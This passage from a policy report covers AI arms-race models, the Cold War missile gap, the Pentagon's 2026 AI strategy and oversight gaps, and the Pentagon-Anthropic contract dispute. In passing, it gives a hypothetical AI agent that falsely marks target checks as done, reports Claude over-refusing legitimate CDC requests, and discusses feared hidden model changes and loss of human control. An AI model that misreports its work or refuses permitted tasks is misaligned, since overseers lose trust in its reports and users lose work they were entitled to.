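Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 73 per cent of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the results for two states with known capabilities approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

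Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety. Learning a rival's strength can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety to win if they discover they are close. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge of each state's strength was safer when the measure of decisiveness, *m*, was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 per cent chance of winning.

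Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with two historical cases. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite publicly in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to launch its own within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons secretly and did not set off a race. They chose these cases to explain the model, so the cases do not test it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* presents another model, in which a state that is behind holds back a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the state is only moderately hostile or not very capable. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the model also implies that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

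The best American and Chinese AI models are only months apart, and anyone can test many of them. The race models imply that this combination is dangerous if a small lead in military AI decides wars, and much less dangerous otherwise.

### Unreliable weapons and other problems with the models

Both models assume that safety slows a team down and gives it no military benefit. But a drone that attacks its own side or stops working under jamming is a bad weapon as well as an unsafe one. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, made a similar point about the Armstrong model, arguing that teams need some safety for their product to work in the real world.

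The Soviet missile programme is an example. In October 1960 a new intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) exploded during its first launch from the Tyuratam test range, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces. Secret sources told the CIA that hundreds of others were dead or injured. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, adds that the range held no launches for the next three months. American analysts expected Soviet leaders to consider reliability. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, an estimate from September 1961, argued that Moscow could put some newer missiles on launchers before testing them thoroughly, but could have little confidence in them.

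The model can include this benefit. Suppose that better performance makes up for a fraction *r* of the speed lost to safety, so that each unit of safety reduces speed by only 1 − *r* units. The leader then chooses a safety level of *D* / (*e*(1 − *r*)). With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.1, that level is 0.1 if *r* is zero, 0.2 if *r* is a half, and complete safety if *r* is 0.9. Competition would therefore reward a good deal of testing if *r* were high.

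The size of *r* depends on the kind of failure. An army has strong reasons to fix a fault that makes its drones miss, and weaker ones to fix a fault that harms only foreign civilians. The strike on the school in Minab, for example, did not stop the American air campaign. In peacetime, a government may also be slow to discover that a weapon is unreliable, because no enemy is trying to defeat it. The need for reliability is therefore a good answer to the fear that racing states will field weapons that don't work, but a much weaker answer to concerns about civilian deaths and accidental escalation.

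The assumption that one side wins the race outright also fits most military AI poorly. Drone designs spread within weeks, and a lead in general-purpose models lasts months. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting over a new fighter jet or tank, because coming second does a state so little harm. Most military AI looks more like a new tank than like the first atomic bomb. But a leader who believes it resembles the bomb will still behave as the more dangerous version of the model predicts, which is why Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype can raise the risk.

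### Rivals and public support for autonomous weapons

Voters could restrain a government that wanted to race, but surveys suggest that many become more willing to support building autonomous weapons when a rival has them. In a Gallup survey reported by Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 39 per cent of Americans supported developing such weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When Gallup asked what the United States should do if other countries developed them first, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32. Gallup questioned 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). In a 2018 survey cited in *Adopting AI* (2023), support for AI in warfare rose by a similar amount, from 30 to 45 per cent, if adversaries were developing it.

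Experiments are better evidence of cause. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, telling people that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased their support for the weapons. Support rose whether those countries were allies or rivals, so fear of an enemy cannot be the whole explanation. People may also come to see the weapons as normal, or infer that they must work. Information about competition did not reduce support for international cooperation to limit the weapons.

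The political scientist Michael Horowitz found something similar in earlier experiments. He said in a lecture that when Americans heard that adversaries already had the technology, "all of a sudden" their moral qualms went away, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Charli Carpenter, whose own 2013 survey had found a majority of Americans opposed, criticised part of this work in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). In some questions, Horowitz had asked people to assume that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. The answers are a poor measure of what people think unprompted, but they are more relevant to what happens after officials have made those claims in public.

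Concern about mistakes has the opposite effect. In an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

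In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular in every country. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were more supportive of military AI in general. To the researchers' surprise, so were people who thought AI was risky. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them see military AI as a strategic necessity. That would fit a security dilemma, but the survey found only a correlation and cannot show why these people were more supportive.

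Most Americans don't want to give up safety for speed, though. In the same Gallup research, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred speed (Vigers and Lall). Even when a Fox News poll mentioned China directly, only two in ten voters chose rapid development to stay ahead of it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, reports that 49 per cent supported research on AI-controlled weapons without deployment and 21 per cent supported deployment. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found that 74 per cent favoured a monitored treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

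A government that says it is behind can therefore expect more public support for building weapons, but probably not for testing them less. However, armed forces seldom publicise a shorter test programme, so voters are unlikely to hear of the cut and object.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, a missile able to reach the United States. Within three months it had launched two satellites. American intelligence agencies had expected the first operational missiles in 1960 or 1961, but now expected them about two years earlier, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. The CIA's formal estimate that December, *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), forecast up to ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 one year later, and 500 two or three years after the first ten. The analysts knew of only four launches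 from the new test range, two of which had carried the satellites.

The later estimates fell as evidence improved. The Air Force dissented in each of the three below.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers expected in 1961 | Air Force view |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 | 185 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961 | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at the time | About 50 |
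| Later analysis | 4 in mid-1961 | – |

In the first of these estimates, the Air Force disagreed mainly with the forecasts for later years. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have 640 launchers by mid-1963, but the actual number was 91.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error. In February 1959 he said that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June presented this as fact. A year after the speech, the CIA had not identified any launch sites in the field. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, and nobody could find signs of activity on that scale. The Air Force thought American intelligence was missing the evidence.

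Satellite photographs settled the argument over the missile gap. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to suspected missile sites, which ended those flights. That August an American Corona satellite returned the first usable pictures from space. By summer 1961 satellite pictures had revealed two missile complexes under development, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had told the CIA that the gap was a hoax. In September American intelligence made a "sharp downward revision" to its estimate. The Soviet leaders had apparently decided to field only a few of their first ICBMs, which were reliable but cumbersome, and to wait for a better model. American analysts had seen the tests continue and wrongly assumed that large numbers of missiles would follow.

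Several people gained from the claim while it lasted. Khrushchev got credit for a force that hardly existed. Air Force generals used the claim to challenge President Eisenhower's defence policy, often with support from Senators Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy. The columnist Joseph Alsop promoted it in the press, then reported the lower estimate days after its completion. The Army and Navy gave much lower figures, which also suited their interests but were closer to the truth, so self-interest was not a guide to which service was right. Parkinson and Potter note that the August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes that supported the short-term interests of individual services.

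The United States had 40 ICBMs in 1961, ten times the Soviet total, and more than 1,000 by 1965, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. They argue that because Washington believed it was behind, it pursued a risky development strategy that it might otherwise have avoided.

The missile gap case is strong evidence that false belief in a gap can speed up an arms programme, but not that it lowers safety. Most of the US build-up also came after September 1961, when the US government knew it was ahead, so the mistake cannot explain all of it. Programmes already under way are hard to stop, and by then the Soviet Union was seriously building up its own force, which had about 1,500 ICBM launchers by 1972.

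Correcting the same mistake about military AI would be harder. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is difficult to count, unlike planes and missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Satellites could spot the large, fixed ICBM sites of the 1960s, but they can't see a drone's software.

### Race language as an argument against regulation

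In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that talk of an AI race has become a reason to remove safety rules. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and cites OpenAI's description of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Vice President Vance's 2025 warning in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the United States would lose to China without it, but the ban did not become law.

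According to Abiri, the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions, all of them false:

1. A lead gained by moving faster will last. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.
2. Rules slow innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and compares them to the environmental standards that helped to create electric-car companies such as Tesla and BYD.
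3. Moving faster without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri replies that it spreads tools for disinformation, hacking and biological weapons, and eventually risks AI that nobody can control.

The reply to the first assumption is the most convincing for military AI, although a few months can matter a lot in hacking. The second reply is less convincing because, while investors may like clear rules, testing a weapon takes time, as the Navy found with its Fire Scout helicopter. The third is mostly about civilian AI and systems more capable than today's. For weapons, the immediate concern is that the old rules do not suit AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that deployment has already outpaced these rules, since most were written for systems that follow fixed instructions and do not adapt.

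Rendall and colleagues think that a race to build AI far more capable than people would risk a rival winning, a war starting, or humans losing control of the AI. They write that China does not yet appear set on such a race and that the United States should avoid provoking one.

The strongest counterargument is that a large lead lets the leader take more care over safety. In the Armstrong model, when enmity is at its maximum, a leader that widens its lead from 0.1 to 0.4 can cut the chance of disaster from 90 to 60 per cent. If the rival is also less careful, slowing down could let the rival win with less testing. A state that accepted this argument would want to move fast now to have time for testing later.

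This works only if the rival does not also speed up and the race does not make the two sides more hostile. Suppose the leader increases its lead from 0.4 to 0.5, but enmity rises from 0.5 to 1. Its safety level then falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The leader also has to use its lead for testing. If it removes checks while it is ahead, as the United States may be doing under its 2026 military AI strategy, it takes the risks of the race without the benefit that was supposed to justify them.

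## The 2026 US military AI strategy and the state of oversight

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to take more risks to get there sooner. In the six-page memorandum, issued as a strategy by the Department of War (2026), he told commanders to "build on" an American lead in using AI and did not claim that the United States was behind. He also called military AI a race that the fastest would win. Many of the Pentagon's safeguards for AI were already weak, so the strategy cannot have caused all their problems.

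### A lead, a race and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth listed the American advantages as computing power, better models, start-ups, capital markets and two decades of combat data "that no other military can replicate". He did not estimate the size of the lead or how quickly it might disappear, and he did not name China in the public text. His most quoted instruction was to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

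Hegseth did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users want. An AI agent told to clear a backlog of target checks would be badly aligned if it marked files as checked without reading them. But officials also use the word for agreement between offices. Hegseth used it that way elsewhere in the memorandum, when he ordered that existing AI guidance "aligns with" his directives. If he meant the same here, he was only accepting that the services might adopt different tools before they had a common plan. The technical meaning seems more likely in a strategy about AI models, but either reading is consistent with the text.

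Even a side that is ahead may reason as Hegseth did if it expects to lose its lead soon. In the race models described earlier, a team cuts safety when its rival is close, even if the team is ahead. Armed forces also go without a useful tool's benefits while it waits for approval. Suppose that software for planning supply routes would save two lives a month, and that three more months of testing would have a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people. Testing would save five lives on average, but six people would die during the delay whom the software would have saved, so fielding it now would be slightly better. If the chance were 30 per cent, testing would save 15 lives on average and be well worth the delay. The right choice depends on the tool, but Hegseth applied the same rule to chatbots and weapons.

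### Seven projects and a 30-day rule

Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects" to show the rest of the department how fast it should work.

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Combat | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
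| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Faster simulations of war against enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence about an enemy into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deter enemies with "dynamic pressure" (the public text does not explain further) |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Give three million staff access to leading models |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Develop AI agents for administrative work |

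Each project has one leader, who reports every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth wanted users to demonstrate all seven within six months. He also gave every service, combatant command and agency 30 days to name at least three follow-on projects of its own. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which Stanley leads, ranks the efforts "by speed and impact".

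The office also has to measure how quickly the projects deploy software, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Funding is to depend mainly on usage and effect. Hegseth did not order the office to measure errors, accidents or near misses. Managers could report failures under "mission impact", but they have little reason to when their budgets depend on usage.

He also told the office to arrange for the latest models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. The rule could improve safety, since a year-old model may make more mistakes than its replacement, but it leaves little time for testing. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that testing an AI system can take longer than developing the next version, and that small changes in training can significantly alter a model's behaviour. If a company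 released a model every two months and full testing took three, testers would finish with each model after the next had come out. Automated tests could fit into 30 days, but they would not show how tired officers use the model in a crisis.

### Waivers and "blockers"

A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that the Pentagon made for itself. It cannot waive an act of Congress, such as the law that requires operational testing of major weapons. But many of the safeguards for military AI are only Pentagon policy, including the ethical principles for AI, the special review of autonomous weapons and even the legal review of new weapons. Wood and Hamilton explain that the US military has carried out these legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, and that a Pentagon directive now requires them. On a plain reading, the board could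 waive the department's procedure for checking that a weapon complies with the law of armed conflict, although that law would still bind American forces. Hegseth did not require the board to publish its waivers.

Hegseth's reference to testing is ambiguous. He told staff to eliminate "blockers to" a list that includes data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation. Read literally, this means removing whatever slows testing down. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO had called for something similar a month earlier, when it urged the Pentagon to update its testing policies so that troops would get weapons sooner. But Hegseth's list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself one of the obstacles. A programme manager could take this as permission to shorten a test.

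He also redefined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its work on making AI safe and trustworthy. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he rejected models with ideological "tuning" and ordered that contracts allow "any lawful use" of a company's AI. That clause is central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He did not repeal the existing ethical principles, but he told the CDAO to align all AI guidance with the memorandum.

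### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon, and its four aims are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

Under assurance, agencies must ensure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test it rigorously. The order defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to make it pursue given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. The president therefore required in June something very similar to what Hegseth had seemed willing to give up for speed in January. The order also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods, and called for a test range for national security uses of AI.

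The memorandum's section on accountability is narrower than its name suggests. It forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and mostly protects the rights of Americans. The memorandum mentions civilians in war only in its introduction, where Trump wrote that AI can help to minimise harm to them. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for compliance. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an assessment by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that this places accountability in the chain of command and not with outside regulators. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, was harsher, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

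NSPM-11 replaced a Biden administration memorandum, but two former officials thought the change was modest. Jack Shanahan, the general who founded Project Maven, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the new memo was not "a dramatic break" and put the right emphasis on testing. He also warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". Horowitz, whose experiments on public opinion appear earlier, had helped write the Biden policies as a Pentagon official and also saw more continuity than change.

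### Three of ten posts

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. In 2022 it adopted a plan with 64 lines of effort for applying them. Auditors at GAO reported on its progress in October 2026. The responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete in April, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The Pentagon had therefore finished 35 efforts, or 55 per cent, in about four years. This percentage is a rough measure because it counts a minor training task the same as a testing standard.

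The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other priorities got in the way, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that the council could have helped with. Joint Staff officials, for example, had trouble coordinating their share of the 2022 plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it meets, and GAO thinks the council could stop meeting again.

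GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) summarises the answers:

- Four said that no requirements for the project matched the Pentagon's own responsible-AI tenets.
- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
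- Nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

These answers show that some projects lacked basic checks. They don't show how many, because the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI and GAO warned that its sample was not representative. Some obstacles were practical. Bot Mutiny reported that the Marine Corps said responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, and that the Air Force complained that companies would not reveal enough about their models.

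The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but GAO lists both recommendations as open. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. A separate GAO review found that Pentagon policy did not require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, including which testing terms to put in a contract, so one office can repeat another's mistakes.

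### The independent testing office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the officers who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, saying this would save money and remove duplication. The 2027 budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

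A smaller central office has fewer people to challenge test results, though the number of tests need not fall in proportion, because the armed services do most of their own testing. Independent testers are particularly useful for AI because developers can unintentionally choose test conditions that resemble the training data, so they are not the best judges of whether a test was hard enough. For example, a drone that recognises tanks in the Californian desert may fail in snow.

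### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before fielding.

Even senior officers have believed that the directive requires a human to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called a colonel who said so in 2021 "simply wrong". The colonel was discussing the 2012 version, but the 2023 version uses the same standard of appropriate judgment. A commander could therefore choose an area, a time limit and a type of target, and then let a weapon find the targets. The confusion persisted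 in June 2026, when an official defended current policy by telling reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The directive also excludes cyber tools, unarmed drones and systems that are not weapons. Maven, which proposes targets but does not attack them, probably falls outside it. Stricter rules on autonomous weapons might therefore have made no difference to the strike on the school in Minab.

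NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Shanahan thought that was enough time for modest changes but not for an overhaul. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also argued for updating the existing definitions. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He had received no answer when NOTUS interviewed him about a week later. On 23 September, almost three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still described the existing review as current policy. No new version of the directive appears to have come out by early December.

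Congress could put the review beyond the reach of the Barrier Removal Board by writing it into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted in June to do that in its draft of the annual defence policy bill. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon keep records of how targets were chosen and a database of failures and near misses. The independent testing office would judge whether the weapons worked against an enemy that adapts. That would be a large new job for an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds. Liang reported that the House committee's version was much less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

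Neither draft is law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a later text dated 8 December, includes standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones.

### Race, staffing or ideology

The dates rule out the January strategy as the cause of many of these problems.

| Problem | Date | Could the strategy have caused it? |
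|---|---|---|
| Responsible-AI council did not meet | Late 2024 to August 2025 | No |
| Staff of the testing office roughly halved | May 2025 | No |
| Gaps in the ten projects that GAO examined | Survey from June to August 2025 | No |
| Seven of ten responsible-AI posts empty | February 2026 | Hardly, only a month later |
| 29 of 64 efforts incomplete | April 2026 | At most in part, since the plan dates from 2022 |
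| Proposed cut of two-thirds to the testing office's budget | 2027 request, April 2026 | Possibly |

The earlier neglect looks more like the result of a small office having too much to do than of a decision to sacrifice safety for speed. The council stopped meeting while Joe Biden was still president, and part of the work that displaced it was about safety, including help with a government-wide effort on AI risks. Concern about a race with China is older than the strategy, though, and could have caused some of the neglect.

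Reorganisation is another likely cause. The CDAO had reported directly to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. The official responsible for removing obstacles to AI therefore also oversees the office that is supposed to keep it safe, and complaints from that office's staff must pass through more levels of management to reach the secretary.

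Ideology also played a part. Hegseth put responsible AI in the same paragraph as diversity programmes, and Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". Officials with these views would probably have cut the same offices even without a foreign rival. Neither NSPM-11 nor the January memorandum mentions China by name.

Companies gain from parts of the strategy. A 30-day deadline for new models favours developers that release them often, and faster approvals bring in revenue sooner. But the strategy also contains two provisions that vendors would be very unlikely to have written themselves. Hegseth required designs that let the Pentagon replace one company's component with another's, and he ordered contract terms that stop vendors from restricting how the military uses their models.

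The case for a race effect is strongest for the new rules. Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and gave this as the reason for measuring deployment speed and accepting more risk. Officials sometimes use a rival to justify what they wanted to do anyway, so his explanation doesn't prove his motive. But it shows that a government can use race reasoning to loosen its checks while saying that it is ahead. The weaknesses that GAO found will look more like the result of upheaval than of policy if the Pentagon fills the seven posts and gives the council a charter. Upheaval will be a much less convincing explanation if the weaknesses persist after the reorganisation.

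### Lives lost to delay and lives lost to haste

The best argument for the strategy is that slow approval also does harm. Soldiers die when they lack a tool that works, and a commander with poor intelligence may hit the wrong building. If AI makes strikes more precise, as Trump wrote in NSPM-11, delaying it also leads to civilian deaths. But only testing can establish how precise a system is, and Airwars found no evidence that early use of Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

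The Pentagon also points out that its legal duties have not changed. Its official told NOTUS that the military complies with all US laws and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Horowitz was less worried than the senators about changes to the directive because he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought any policy might be outdated within six months. These are fair points, but a commander who is legally responsible for a strike may have no way of knowing that the software has a fault, so holding commanders responsible does not remove the need to find faults before the software is used.

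The Brennan Center argues for stronger oversight of military AI. Its estimate of the Pentagon's AI spending had to leave out secret programmes, which only Congress and the department's internal watchdogs can examine. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for safeguards in the 2027 defence policy bill. Owen Daniels of CSET told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI", because testing teaches operators what a system can and cannot do. The Pentagon's 2022 plan similarly presented responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, on the grounds that troops hesitate to use software they do not trust.

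Wood and Hamilton accept that reviews are too slow but do not want to weaken them. They would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review happens during development instead of at the end, when fixing a defect can mean redoing every version built on it. Companies could choose whether to use the advisers. That would make industry more likely to accept the scheme, but the companies that most needed advice could turn it down.

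## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on use

In March 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, after it refused to drop its bans on using its models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. One federal court has since ruled for the company and another for the Pentagon, which still excludes Claude from its supply chain. Competition among American AI companies gave the Pentagon other suppliers, and this mattered more in the dispute than fear of China, which played little visible part.

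### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always ruled out the two disputed uses, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them with software or see how the Pentagon was using the model.

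In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for office staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Such a clause lets the armed forces use a model for anything the law does not forbid, even if the supplier thinks the model is unfit for it.

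The dates below come from Lin's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which includes a list of court filings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and sets a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth tells military contractors to end all business with the company |
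| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 26 March | Lin, in San Francisco, suspends Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
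| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

At the February meeting Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused his terms, or else to invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Claude is both a danger to the armed forces and indispensable to them.

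Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the justification for the label in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, when Anthropic received formal notice, and wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case

Voters elect the president and Congress, not the head of an AI company, to decide how the country fights. A firm that sells missiles does not keep a say in where the armed forces fire them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". As an example, Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, which a commander under fire may not have time to do.

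Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, supported the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects when a vendor the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

The Pentagon also denied wanting either of the disputed uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, Anthropic's limits only added a supplier's right to enforce them.

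Officials also feared that a restricted model would fail in combat. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, mentioned the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Models sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

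The Pentagon's evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own product is much weaker. In his memo, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic answered that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then stopped pressing that claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, though tests can miss such changes. The government also conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

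### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company knew from training and testing where its models fail. Reliability matters more for weapons than for drafting memos because a mistaken strike cannot be undone.

Anthropic objected to surveillance because it believed AI makes new kinds possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies can, for example, buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts working by hand could study only a small part of such data, but a model could combine records on millions of people. An "any lawful use" clause would allow this unless Congress or the courts prohibited it.

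The law on weapons has a similar gap. No US statute bans weapons that choose their own targets, and Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, which the department can change. Parnell described what the Pentagon wanted in February, but a contract would also have bound it afterwards.

Anthropic's position also has a weakness, which is that "mass surveillance" has no settled definition. Somebody has to decide the hard cases, and a private company doesn't answer to voters. It would be better for Congress to set the limits, but the Senate committee's draft rules on autonomous weapons are not law, and Anthropic had to decide in February what it would sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which makes it hard to argue that the company was holding troops hostage, as Hegseth suggested.

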